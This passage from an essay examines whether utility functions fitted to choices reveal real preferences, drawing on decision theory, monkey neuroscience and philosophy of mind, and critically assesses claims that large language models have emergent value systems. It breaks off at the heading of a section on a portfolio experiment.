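So anyone who wants to infer a chooser's psychology from the theorem needs a further assumption connecting the utility function to the chooser's actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption must either be an empirical claim or be true by definition, and that neither option works.

As an empirical claim about people, the view that utility causes choice conflicts with the evidence. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can reconcile the two choices by adding a love of bargains to the shopper's utility function. But if every impulse and bias counts as part of utility, then utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

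If the assumption holds by definition, then every sufficiently consistent chooser has utilities, but nothing guarantees that they correspond to what she desires. Meacham and Weisberg call these utility∗ and see little use for them. Utility∗ is enough for an economist who treats utility as an index of choice, since she only wants it to predict choices. The argument is a problem for people who want the theorem to show more than this, such as someone who infers from GPT-4o's coherent answers that it must have values, though it doesn't show that such values are absent. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that psychologists have to do serious empirical work to find out what utilities are.

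That work can use evidence other than choices. In Meacham and Weisberg's example about degrees of belief, a person wins a prize if the statement she picks is true. She hardly needs to think when choosing between 2 + 2 = 4 and George W. Bush being an alien, but she would have to think harder when choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. How long she takes presumably depends on how far apart the two probabilities are for her, which an ordering alone doesn't record. Dietrich and List make a similar point using Sen's example of a dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest politely takes the medium one, but if the large apple is gone he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices. He may have complicated preferences about apples in company, or simple preferences and a rule of politeness that overrides them. We can't tell which from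 his choices at the table, but we could ask him.

### Value signals in monkeys' brains

Researchers have been able to look for the graded quantity directly in monkeys. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported an experiment in which two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Coloured squares on a screen showed each offer. Their colour indicated the juice, and their number indicated the amount. A monkey chose by moving its eyes to one side. In one session, a monkey was roughly indifferent between one drop of juice A and four drops of juice B, so the researchers counted one drop of A as worth four of B.

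They recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Some cells fired more strongly when the offer of one particular juice was more valuable. Others followed the value of whichever offer the monkey chose, so they would fire about equally for one drop of A and four drops of B, though the taste and the quantity differed. A third group indicated only which juice the monkey had chosen. The activity hardly depended on where the offers appeared or which way the eyes moved. In this respect the value signals resemble utilities more than logits, because a logit is tied to a letter in one prompt.

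In 2014, William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz tested whether brain activity also tracks the utilities that economists measure from gambles. They measured the utility of juice for two monkeys, using essentially the same method that gave Ann's utility for $40. They found the certain amount of juice that a monkey liked as much as an even gamble between a very small and a large amount, and gave it a utility halfway between the utilities of those two amounts. They then divided the resulting intervals in the same way. The monkeys' utility curves were S-shaped, meaning that each additional bit of juice added more utility than the last when the amounts were small, and less when they were large.

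The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than predicted. They gave the monkeys 50-50 gambles at the low end, middle and high end of the range, each with two outcomes 0.3 ml apart, so the better outcome always beat the average by 0.15 ml. The neurons responded most to the win in the middle, where the utility curve was steepest, so their response followed the utility gained rather than the volume.

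Like Ben's utilities for money, the monkeys' curves could have come from their attitude to risk rather than from how much they valued each amount of juice. But their dopamine responses followed roughly the same curve when juice arrived unexpectedly outside the task, with no gamble to accept or refuse. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect this match between a function inferred from gambles and a signal in the brain.

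Recording a signal doesn't establish that it causes the choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad estimated values from the monkeys' choices and then looked for cells whose activity matched them. The activity could match because the cells drive the decision, or because they reflect a decision made elsewhere in the brain. A cell that tracks the value of the chosen juice can't do so until the choice is at least under way. The dopamine response to juice came after the choice, so it can't have caused that choice, though it might affect later ones through learning.

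To find out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choices change. Padoa-Schioppa's group did this in a 2020 study led by Sébastien Ballesta, passing electric current through the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex. A weak current raised the apparent value of the offers and shifted choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. A stronger current disrupted the comparison and made choices more erratic. Together with the recordings, this is good evidence that utility causes choice when monkeys choose between juices. Probes and steering are analogous methods for language models, but the monkey results give no reason to expect the same answer in a network without an orbitofrontal cortex.

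### Why a preference is not simply a brain signal

Dietrich and List are realists about preferences, but they reject attempts to explain choices by brain processes instead of mental states. They accept that the physical facts about an animal determine all the other facts about it, but they think it is a fallacy to conclude that the best explanation of its behaviour must therefore be physical. On this view, we would be wary of using evidence like this to identify a monkey's preference with the firing of certain cells.

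Their example is a cat that appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. A neuroscientist could try to explain this by tracing the effects of the smell through the cat's nervous system to its muscles, but in practice would fail. It is much easier to say that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner then gives it evidence of food in the living room, we can revise the belief we attribute to the cat and predict that it will go there. Adjusting the neural explanation would be a huge task. Similarly, someone whose computer crashes after they install a program should look for a software error before tracing electrons through the processor.

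The psychological explanation works because it leaves out physical detail that makes no difference to what the cat does. Many different brain states could amount to the same desire for food, and an explanation that listed them would miss what they have in common. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer were right to keep economics separate from neuroscience, but wrong to conclude that economics should not refer to mental states. Recordings of brain activity can still help to decide between two psychological theories.

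This weakens the link between preferences and any particular signal. If creatures with very different brains can have a preference for food, then a creature with no orbitofrontal value cells, or a network with no equivalent, could still have preferences.

### Dispositions with many possible causes

Guala, in *Preferences*, takes this separation of levels further and gives up the claim that preferences are mental. On his account a preference is a disposition. Salt is soluble because something about it makes it dissolve in water, and people knew that it was soluble long before they knew about ions. Similarly, an agent prefers x to y if something about the agent makes it choose x when it believes that both are available. The disposition has a causal basis, but one can attribute the preference without knowing what that basis is.

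Guala's example is Tony, who once became ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, the memory made him feel sick. The second time, he felt nothing, but he remembered the illness and decided against it. By the third time, he avoided pepperoni out of habit. The three refusals had different causes, yet it is correct and useful to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

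The causal basis of a preference need not be psychological. Suppose a buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price, and to save effort always picks the car that wins on two of the three. With some combinations of strengths, she will pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A hiring committee can produce the same cycle when three members vote on pairs of candidates, even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. Asking the buyer in a different way might make her consistent, but the committee would have to change its voting rules. Guala therefore assigns the study of these causes to sociology for committees, engineering for robots and psychology for humans.

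Functionalists agree that preferences have many possible bases and conclude that committees and robots can have mental states too. Guala replies that this conclusion would be informative only if one science of the mind explained the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and that no such science exists. Much of this disagreement is about the word "mental". Both sides think preferences are real, help to explain choices, and are not identical with those choices.

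A more serious worry about dispositions is that they explain very little. Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Guala concedes that citing a disposition doesn't explain the mechanism. It can still support predictions about new situations. A removal firm that knows a vase is fragile, for example, knows to pack it carefully. Biologists apply the idea to animals whose minds we know little about. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, so their behaviour varies systematically with costs and benefits. Applied to a language model, the dispositional view goes beyond a record of past answers, because it implies what the model would choose in cases nobody has tried. But it leaves open whether the model computes a value for each outcome.

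### Two machines that choose identically

The differences between these views are easiest to see in an artificial case. Suppose two machines answer forced-choice questions about the same 500 outcomes. The value machine stores one number for each outcome, compares the two numbers and picks the outcome with the higher number. The table machine stores only the answer for each of the 124,750 pairs, which it looks up. Their answers are identical and perfectly consistent, so the fitting procedure gives both machines the same utilities, with a held-out accuracy of 100%.

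The two machines behave differently when an engineer alters them. If she raises the car's stored number enough to move it from 300th place to 100th, the value machine changes its answers on 200 pairs at once, and its answers remain consistent. To get the same result from the table machine, she has to rewrite 200 entries. If she rewrites only the entry for the first and third outcomes, the table machine picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, a cycle that no change to a stored value could produce.

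An investigator who only read the machines' memories could miss the difference between them. If the table has a row for each outcome, with a 1 for every outcome it beats and a 0 for every outcome it loses to, then the sum of the row is the number of outcomes it beats. These sums work as a utility function. The investigator could therefore read every outcome's utility from the table machine's memory with a simple linear formula, even though the machine looks up one entry per question and never adds up a row. This example shows the problem with relying on recordings alone, in a case where the mechanism is fully known.

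Christopher Clarke made a related objection to Dietrich and List in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* (2020). He argued that functionalist claims about mental states reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, unless functionalists restrict what counts as a cognitive variable. The table machine illustrates the difficulty. "The number of outcomes that the car beats" is a fact about the machine, and it varies with the machine's choices exactly as a utility should. If such facts count as cognitive variables, saying that the machine has a utility for the car adds nothing to a description of its answers. A functionalist could exclude the row sums by requiring that a variable be something an engineer can change on its own, with the right choices changing as a result. But Clarke considers such restrictions unwelcome, and they fit badly with functionalism, which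 was attractive because it ignored how the machinery works.

Clarke also objected that functionalist hypotheses carry risky commitments about how an agent's choice dispositions can change. This can be an advantage, because it makes the hypotheses testable. If GPT-4o has a stored value for the car, changing that value should affect its choices about kayaks, parrots and money together, and a researcher could find that it doesn't.

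Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that we can call beliefs and desires real without finding parts inside the system that match them. On his account, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Shapes called gliders seem to travel across the grid. No cell moves, and gliders aren't part of the rules, but someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid far more quickly than someone who calculates every cell.

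Dennett's criterion is easy to apply to choices. Recording the winner of each of the 124,750 pairs takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of the 500 outcomes takes only about 3,800 bits, and it reproduces every answer of either machine. By this criterion, a ranking can be real even when the answers are quite noisy. If a ranking matched 92% of GPT-4o's answers across all the pairs, listing the exceptions would take about another 50,000 bits, and the total would still be less than half the length of the full record.

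Dennett accepted that two observers may find different imperfect patterns in the same behaviour, and that there may be no further fact about which of them has found the agent's true beliefs. Similarly, if two rankings of outcomes were equally accurate and equally short, there might be no further fact about which one captured GPT-4o's true preferences. Dennett called his position a mild realism and placed it between the views of Paul Churchland, who denied that beliefs and desires exist, and Jerry Fodor, who wanted them to be distinct inner states that cause behaviour. A short description can't establish on its own that such inner states exist, since the same ranking describes both machines.

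Most of these authors don't discuss lookup tables of pairs, so some of the following verdicts are extrapolations from their views:

| View | Does the value machine have utilities? | Does the table machine? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | Yes | Yes | The same function fits both sets of answers |
| Causal | Yes | No | Only the value machine compares stored values |
| Meacham and Weisberg | Choices can't settle it | Choices can't settle it | Someone has to examine the mechanism |
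| Dietrich and List | Provisionally | Provisionally | The same preference ordering explains both, until a better theory replaces it |
| Hausman | Only if it evaluates the outcomes | Probably not | Looking up an answer is not a judgement about everything relevant |
| Guala | Yes | Yes | They have the same dispositions with different causal bases |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes | The same short description works for both |

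The "yes" in the causal row needs a qualification. The value machine always picks the option with the higher stored value, however small the difference, so its answers reveal the order of those values but not their spacing. A fitted utility gap of 1.5 therefore need not match any gap between the stored values, even though the causal view describes this machine perfectly.

A language model can't be a table of pairs. A table for the 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues use would need about 18 million entries, and a model can also answer questions about outcomes that nobody has described before. But it needn't be a value machine, since it might compare the two options directly, feature by feature, as the car buyer does. If the features in each comparison mostly favored the same option, its choices would mostly fit one ranking, even though it never computed a separate value for either option.

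## The claim that language models have emergent value systems

If Mazeika and colleagues are right, large language models are more like the value machine than the table machine. They tested 23 models and concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and that models rank outcomes and make choices through internal structures. They use "emerge" to mean that developers didn't program the values in, and that the values become more coherent as models become more capable.

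Mazeika and colleagues argue against the view that a model has no values and only repeats biases from its training text. If that view were right, there would be no reason for a model's answers about carbon taxes to fit together with its answers about parrots. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several of the others work, describes models as "optimizing for internally learned values" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*. Whether models have such values matters because Mazeika and colleagues go on to use the fitted numbers to work out how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another.

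Mazeika and colleagues also make a more modest claim in an appendix to the version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They call utilities a "coordinate system" for whatever values an agent holds, and they say that models have values in a decision-theoretic sense. An economist with the representational view could accept this, but not their conclusion that coherent choices suggest "internal utilities" ("genuine internal utilities" in the earlier version).

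### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to choose between outcomes from a set of 500. All the models date from 2023 or 2024. When they write that a property emerges "with scale", their graphs usually show it rising with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects.

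They measured coherence in three ways. For each pair of outcomes, confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the outcome the model picked more often. The cycle rate is the estimated probability that a random trio of outcomes forms a cycle. The third measure is held-out accuracy. The NeurIPS version gives all three for GPT-4o and for the simulated coin-flipper:

| Measure | Coin-flipper | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score |
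| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Cycle rate | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (for the logarithm of the rate) |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

The coin-flipper's confidence is above 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues write that the cycle rate falls below 1% in the largest models, although their own figure for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models they tested, is higher but still low.

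These trends are strong, but the test format may explain part of them. MMLU and the preference questions both ask for the letter of an option. A small model that loses track of which letter goes with which option will do badly on MMLU, and its preferences will look incoherent too, whatever it would have picked if it had followed the question. So some of the apparent emergence of values could be models getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

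One apparent kind of incoherence is that a model may pick the same letter even after the two options are swapped (usually "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. This is a good explanation, and they support it by showing that averaging over the two orders makes a utility function fit much better across many models.

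They also checked whether the utilities depend on the wording of the prompt by asking the questions in seven languages, adding typos, replacing "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and putting the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across these versions. This is important evidence for a value system, because a ranking that appeared only with one English template would hardly count as one.

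### Why models agree with one another

More capable models also have more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with MMLU score, including between models from different companies. They also grouped each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utility of each outcome varied within the group. This variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98.

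Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models have similar utilities because much of their training text is the same. They accept that one could call this training data bias, but they think it matters more than an ordinary bias because utilities have much more structure. This seems fair, since people also get many of their values from what they hear and read while growing up, and the values are still theirs. Repeating biases and having values don't entirely exclude each other, because a model could have picked up a coherent ranking from its training text.

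Still, the agreement is weaker evidence for values than it looks, because a decrease in noise could produce the trend by itself. Two careful measurements of a table's length agree better than two careless ones, though the table hasn't changed. Similarly, if all the models had absorbed roughly the same ranking, but the weaker ones made more random errors when they answered, the utilities would seem to converge as those errors decreased. The agreement also fits poorly with another claim in the NeurIPS version, that AIs are acquiring "their own goals and values".

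### From coherent choices to a value system

Mazeika and colleagues don't set out their argument as a list of steps, but it seems to go like this:

1. The model's choices are coherent.
2. A utility function therefore fits them.
3. The good fit indicates that the choices reflect an underlying order of the outcomes.
4. This order guides what the model does.

A system with an order of this kind has values in a meaningful sense.

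By the ordinal theorem, the first two steps are nearly the same claim, and the data on confidence, cycles and held-out accuracy support both.

The third step depends on what "underlying" means. If it means only that the outcomes can be ranked so that most choices agree with the ranking, the step just restates the fit. If it means that the model would keep the same ranking when asked in another way, the tests with other languages and labels support it. Mazeika and colleagues are looking for a ranking inside the network. The choices can't establish that, because a machine that looked up its answers in a table would make the same ones, so they also trained linear probes, which recovered the utilities from the activations more accurately in larger models.

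For the fourth step, they need evidence that the order affects something besides the choices they fitted it to. They found that larger models come closer to valuing lotteries as expected utility theory requires, but they measured this with forced choices too. Two other experiments bear on this step more directly.

### Means and ends

An agent that acts on its values should also value whatever leads to the outcomes it wants. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of being promoted with a higher salary and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

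Suppose, for illustration, that the promotion is worth 1 to the model and the burnout −1. If Bob's hard work matters only for what it leads to, it should be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and not working should be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The researchers derived utilities for all four states from forced choices, then fitted the pair of values for the endings that best reproduced all four. They called the remaining error the instrumentality loss.

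This loss was lower in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.56. Mazeika and colleagues then repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, for example making a promotion less likely after hard work. The loss was higher and no longer fell as capability increased (correlation 0.13). The low losses therefore weren't just a sign that almost any four numbers would fit.

But a model could pass this test without valuing anything as a means. People often praise hard work, whether or not it leads to a promotion. A model that had picked up this attitude would rate Bob's hard work above his idleness for its own sake, and its utilities would still fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones. A better test would use scenarios in which something unattractive leads to a good result, such as a painful operation that restores someone's sight.

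### Answers in the model's own words

Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire if they could save only one. They then checked whether each model named the option to which it gave the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and across all the models the rate correlated with MMLU score at 0.87.

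This score is better than it may sound. If there were ten paintings to choose from, a random pick would match the top one only 10% of the time, and naming the second-best doesn't count. The result suggests that the utilities aren't merely a product of choosing between "A" and "B".

It is less clear that the utilities guided the answers. If a model names whichever painting its training text mentions most, both when asked openly and in most forced choices, the painting's fame would explain why the two results match. Saying which painting one would save is also very different from saving it. In the main text of the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues write only that values are "correlated with" behaviour in these open-ended questions, which is about as much as the result supports.

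Another experiment used training to change a model's utilities. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, answered preference questions while playing American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, six for each question. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was then trained on 10,196 questions to reproduce how these simulated citizens had split. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its free answers that matched its highest-utility option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%.

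Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities. If the training had changed only how the model picks letters, one might expect the match to collapse. But the model already agreed with the citizens on nearly three quarters of the questions, so its favourite options may often have stayed the same. A test that could separate the two explanations would use questions on which training had reversed the model's preference, and check whether the free answers reversed as well.

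### Which city is larger?

A good model asked which of two cities has more people will answer decisively, and it will rarely rank city A above B, B above C, and C above A. A single score for each city will predict most of its answers, but this does not show that the model values population.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports results from a version of this test. The researchers had three models compare 50 US cities by population, two at a time, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the answers. The scores correlated strongly with the logarithm of each city's census population for DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 31B, but weakly for Qwen 2.5 14B. The paper calls these answers "preferences" in the technical sense that any choice between two options counts as one.

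The other findings about utilities would probably have counterparts when models compare cities by population. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports how well models compare pairs of things on ten numerical attributes. The smallest models did barely better than chance, and larger models were more accurate. As models get better at comparing cities, their scores should also become more similar, because the correct populations are the same for every model.

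Mazeika and colleagues write that a good fit can distinguish random data from data generated by an underlying utility function. A good fit does rule out random data, but that doesn't establish that a utility function generated the answers, because they could express judgments rather than preferences. Answers about city sizes, for example, are neither random nor the product of anyone's values.

The same worry applies to the original experiment. When a model is asked whether it would prefer a cure for cancer or a kayak, it might be judging which one most people would call better, or which one a helpful assistant ought to name. Its answers would then reflect a reliable picture of human values and fit a utility function well, whether or not it had any values of its own.

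A language model's answers as the default assistant may be a performance, like its answers when it simulates a politician. Mazeika and colleagues' results with simulated politicians make this possibility hard to dismiss. The utilities for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez matched closely, which couldn't have happened if either set were mostly noise. So one network can produce an orderly set of utilities for Sanders and a very different one for Trump, and presumably it doesn't share the values of both.

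Models did considerably better at comparing items on numerical attributes when researchers used the number the models gave for each item than when they asked for a direct comparison. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* concludes that models rely on shortcuts when they compare. A model can therefore be able to give a suitable number for each option and not use it to choose. Even if a probe found something like a utility in the network, the choices might have been based on something else.

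### What can be said in reply

Mazeika and colleagues ask the model which state of the world it would prefer. The question about cities specifies population as the quantity to compare, so we would expect population to explain the answers. The preference question doesn't specify a quantity, so the model has to supply its own standard. The fit suggests that it applies much the same standard to kayaks, interest rates and asteroid impacts. "Values" is the ordinary word for a standard that someone uses to decide what they would prefer.

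The researchers also asked each question in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them, as a person filling in a questionnaire might. Whatever makes the answers consistent must already be in the network or the prompt, and the prompt contains nothing about how the options compare.

Consistent answers across independent samples are strong evidence that the ranking is a stable feature of the model. They don't show whether the model is preferring or judging, because its answers about cities are just as consistent and reflect knowledge. The wording of the question helps more, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer, since a model can answer "which would you prefer?" by working out what the assistant character would say.

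A defender of the dispositional view could accept this and say that it doesn't matter. If a network plays the assistant in every conversation, and the assistant reliably picks the cure over the kayak, then users will encounter the assistant's preferences, and for practical purposes the network has them too. This seems right, but it depends on the assistant behaving the same way when it has something to do other than answer questions.

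An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows what is missing. A man goes round a shop with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper bought the wrong thing, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective wrote down the wrong thing. A model's ranking of 500 outcomes could be like either list. To find out which, we would have to see whether the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, and a forced-choice question gives it no opportunity to act.

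### Animals are often more coherent than people

Studies find that animals largely satisfy the axioms of rational choice, which people often violate. There are exceptions, such as the cyclic preferences that Sharoni Shafir found in honeybees in 1994. But if coherence were a good measure of having values, many animals would have more values than people do.

One explanation is that simpler minds satisfy the axioms more easily. Sen's dinner guest looks inconsistent because he cares about manners as well as apples. An animal that attends only to the amount of food would not look inconsistent in this way. People also care about how their choices reflect on them, and they sometimes have desires they wish they didn't have. Their choices are therefore harder to fit with one function, and much of this difficulty comes from having more values.

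Mazeika and colleagues regard utilities as necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value, because a utility function can represent some moral rules only with something like an infinite penalty. One such rule is that torturing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits. The animal studies also raise doubts about whether utilities are necessary, since people plainly have values but often don't have coherent utilities.

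Coherence shows at least that the model understands the questions well enough to give related answers to related ones. It also suggests that some stable standard determines most of the answers, and that the order of the options, the wording and other details of the prompt seldom override it. This would be remarkable in a system that learned from billions of pages by people who disagree with one another. Coherence supports the dispositional view fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the standard is a desire, a judgement or a role, or whether the network stores a value for each outcome.

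It doesn't follow that growing coherence in larger models means a richer set of values, either. It could equally mean that post-training has settled the model into one simple character. The representational, dispositional and causal views can all accommodate the results on coherence, so it is more useful to ask what each would lead us to expect:

| | Representational view | Dispositional view | Causal view |
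| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | No prediction, though a better fit makes the summary more useful | Choices become steadier as models understand the options better | The network computes a clearer value for each outcome, and choices become steadier as a result |
| Consistency | The function covers the kind of question researchers fitted it to, and a new wording may need a new function | The ranking survives new wordings, languages and outcomes | As for the dispositional view, and changing one outcome's value shifts all the choices that involve it |
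| Internals | No prediction | Some mechanism produces the choices, but it need not store a value for each outcome | A graded value exists before the answer, and altering it changes the choice |
| Behaviour | No prediction beyond the choices the function summarises | The model favours the same outcomes when it recognises them in other situations | As for the dispositional view, and altering the value changes behaviour there too |

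## Whether the sizes of the numbers mean anything

A single ranking accounts for most of GPT-4o's choices, but a ranking only gives the order of the options, not how far apart they are. In the earlier example, the fitted utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 make the first gap twice as large as the second. That ratio could reflect something about the model, or it could just be a product of the method.

The gaps between utilities come entirely from how often the model's answers vary, so a model that always gave the same answer to each question would have a clear ranking but no measurable gaps.

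### Confusability as distance

Thurstone took the idea from research on perception. People who lift weights of 100 and 102 grams sometimes say that the lighter one is heavier, and they make this mistake less often as the difference grows. Thurstone assumed that each weight produces an impression that varies a little each time, and that all such impressions lie on a single scale. If the impressions vary by the same amount for every weight, and people confuse the weights in two pairs equally often, the distance between the weights on that scale must be the same in both pairs. He thought the method would work for values too, and in 1927 he used it to scale the seriousness of various crimes as judged by students.

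The frequencies can't confirm his assumption, because they show only how easily people tell two things apart. S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in the 1950s that this differs from how large the difference seems. For example, one can measure loudness in steps that a listener can only just notice. A tone 20 steps above the threshold of hearing sounds much more than twice as loud as a tone 10 steps above it, so the steps don't seem equally large even though they are equally noticeable.

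Preferences raise the same problem. Suppose a traveller picks a holiday in Paris over one in Rome about half the time. She will always pick Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone, but she will still pick Rome over Paris plus a dollar about half the time. On Thurstone's assumption, her perfect consistency about the dollar indicates a large gap, so she should nearly always pick Paris plus a dollar over Rome. Her actual choices violate this prediction, and also a weaker condition called strong stochastic transitivity. She is consistent about the dollar because the comparison is easy, even though a dollar isn't worth much. A language model might likewise always pick $10,001 over $10,000 but pick a car over either sum about half the time.

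With a language model, much of the variation comes from the sampling software. If the logit of "A" is higher by 2, the model answers "A" 88% of the time at temperature 1, but 98% at temperature 0.5 and 73% at temperature 2. The network's computation is the same in all three cases, but the fitted utility gap would be largest at the lowest temperature. Mazeika and colleagues found that the mean utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlate above 0.99 across temperature settings. Multiplying every utility by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so this result suggests that the ratios between gaps are stable, which is all an interval scale needs, but it doesn't establish the gaps' absolute size.

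### What ten identical answers can establish

Frequencies are also a poor guide to large utility gaps, because a model that strongly prefers one option gives the same answer every time. The table lists three possible true frequencies and, for each, the probability that ten independent answers all match and the utility gap that the frequency implies.

| True frequency | Probability of ten out of ten | Thurstonian gap (summed variance 1) | Bradley–Terry gap |
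| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.60 | 1.64 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 3.09 | 6.91 |

When a model chooses the same option ten times out of ten, a researcher can't tell a utility gap of 1.64 from one nearly twice as large. If that pair were the only data, maximum likelihood would make the gap infinite, because a larger gap always makes a unanimous result more probable. Other comparisons and the settings of the fitting software keep it finite. This uncertainty about the gap's size affects a lot of the data, because GPT-4o's average confidence is about 90%, so many of its pairs must be close to unanimous.

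The adaptive sampling that Mazeika and colleagues use helps, because it concentrates on pairs whose utilities lie close together. A large gap is then mostly a sum of small ones, but the sum depends on the formula used to turn choices into utilities. Suppose four outcomes are ranked, and the language model picks each one over the one just below it 84% of the time. The lowest outcome should then beat the highest about once in 700 answers under the Thurstonian formula, and about once in 150 under Bradley–Terry. Ten or twenty answers would almost never show which formula is right, so the fitting method largely determines the size of the biggest gaps.

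### The logit difference

Researchers who can read the token probabilities avoid the ceiling. They can tell a 99% preference from a 99.9% preference after a single question, because the logit difference between "A" and "B" is 4.6 for the first and 6.9 for the second. So the model computes a graded quantity for every forced choice, however one-sided its answers are.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that economists already have a theory of this quantity. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden developed the conditional logit, a random utility model for choices among several options, such as ways of getting to work. Each option i has a systematic utility uᵢ plus some noise τεᵢ, where τ sets the amount of noise and each εᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel draw falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). The proof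 that this model gives the softmax function is short:

1. Option i wins if, for every other option j, εⱼ is less than εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ.
2. For a given value of εᵢ, the probability of this is the product of the separate Gumbel probabilities, because the draws are independent.
3. Averaging over all values of εᵢ gives 1/K, where K is the sum of e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over every option j, including i itself.
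4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e^(uᵢ/τ) gives e^(uᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of e^(uⱼ/τ).

This is exactly how a language model turns logits into probabilities at temperature τ, with uᵢ as the logit of token i. Buchanan and Foster call this "a formal equivalence, not a metaphor" in the slides for a talk, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (2026). McFadden had to estimate u from people's choices, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read the logits directly.

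The equivalence is correct, but it holds for any text the model writes. When a model continues a recipe, "salt" and "sugar" also have logits, so in this sense the model has a utility for each word. The theorem doesn't establish whether the outcome labeled "A" has a utility separate from that of the letter.

Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of a letter equals κV + ζ, where V is the utility of the option it labels, ζ is the same for every token in a prompt, and κ converts units of utility into logits. Subtracting one letter's logit from the other's cancels ζ. They acknowledge that the network's architecture doesn't guarantee that V will behave like a stable preference, so they test whether it does.

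### Splitting the difference

Let d(x, y) be the logit difference in favour of x when the model chooses between x and y, after correcting for the order of the options. This number depends on the pair and the prompt. The gaps between the outcomes' utilities are meaningful only if d(x, y) = v(x) − v(y), where v(x) is the same whichever outcome x is compared with.

If the logit d(x, y) for choosing x over y equals the difference in value v(x) − v(y), the differences must add up. Suppose d(x, y) is 1.2 and d(y, z) is 0.8. Then d(x, z) should be 2.0, because v(y) cancels. If the researcher observes 1.5 instead, the model still ranks x above y and y above z, but no assignment of values to the three outcomes reproduces all three differences. The logits therefore don't give an interval scale here.

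The differences might add up on another scale, because the logistic formula is only one way to link utility gaps to choice frequencies. A different link function could stretch large differences relative to small ones. For example, raising each logit difference to the power 1.8 turns 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 into roughly 1.4, 0.7 and 2.1, and the first two then sum to the third. The normal curve in the Thurstonian model doesn't work in this case, because it predicts that the language model will pick x over z 89% of the time, while a logit difference of 1.5 corresponds to 82%.

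With a single trio, a suitable choice of link function can nearly always repair the scale. A second trio makes this harder. Suppose its two smaller differences are also 1.2 and 0.8, but its outer difference is 1.9. Any link function must treat 1.2 and 0.8 the same way in both trios, so the two outer differences should be equal. They aren't, so no link function can repair the scale for both trios. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a general condition of this kind. It compares choice probabilities across sets of four outcomes and, together with some technical assumptions, guarantees an interval scale without specifying the link function in advance.

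### The portfolio experiment

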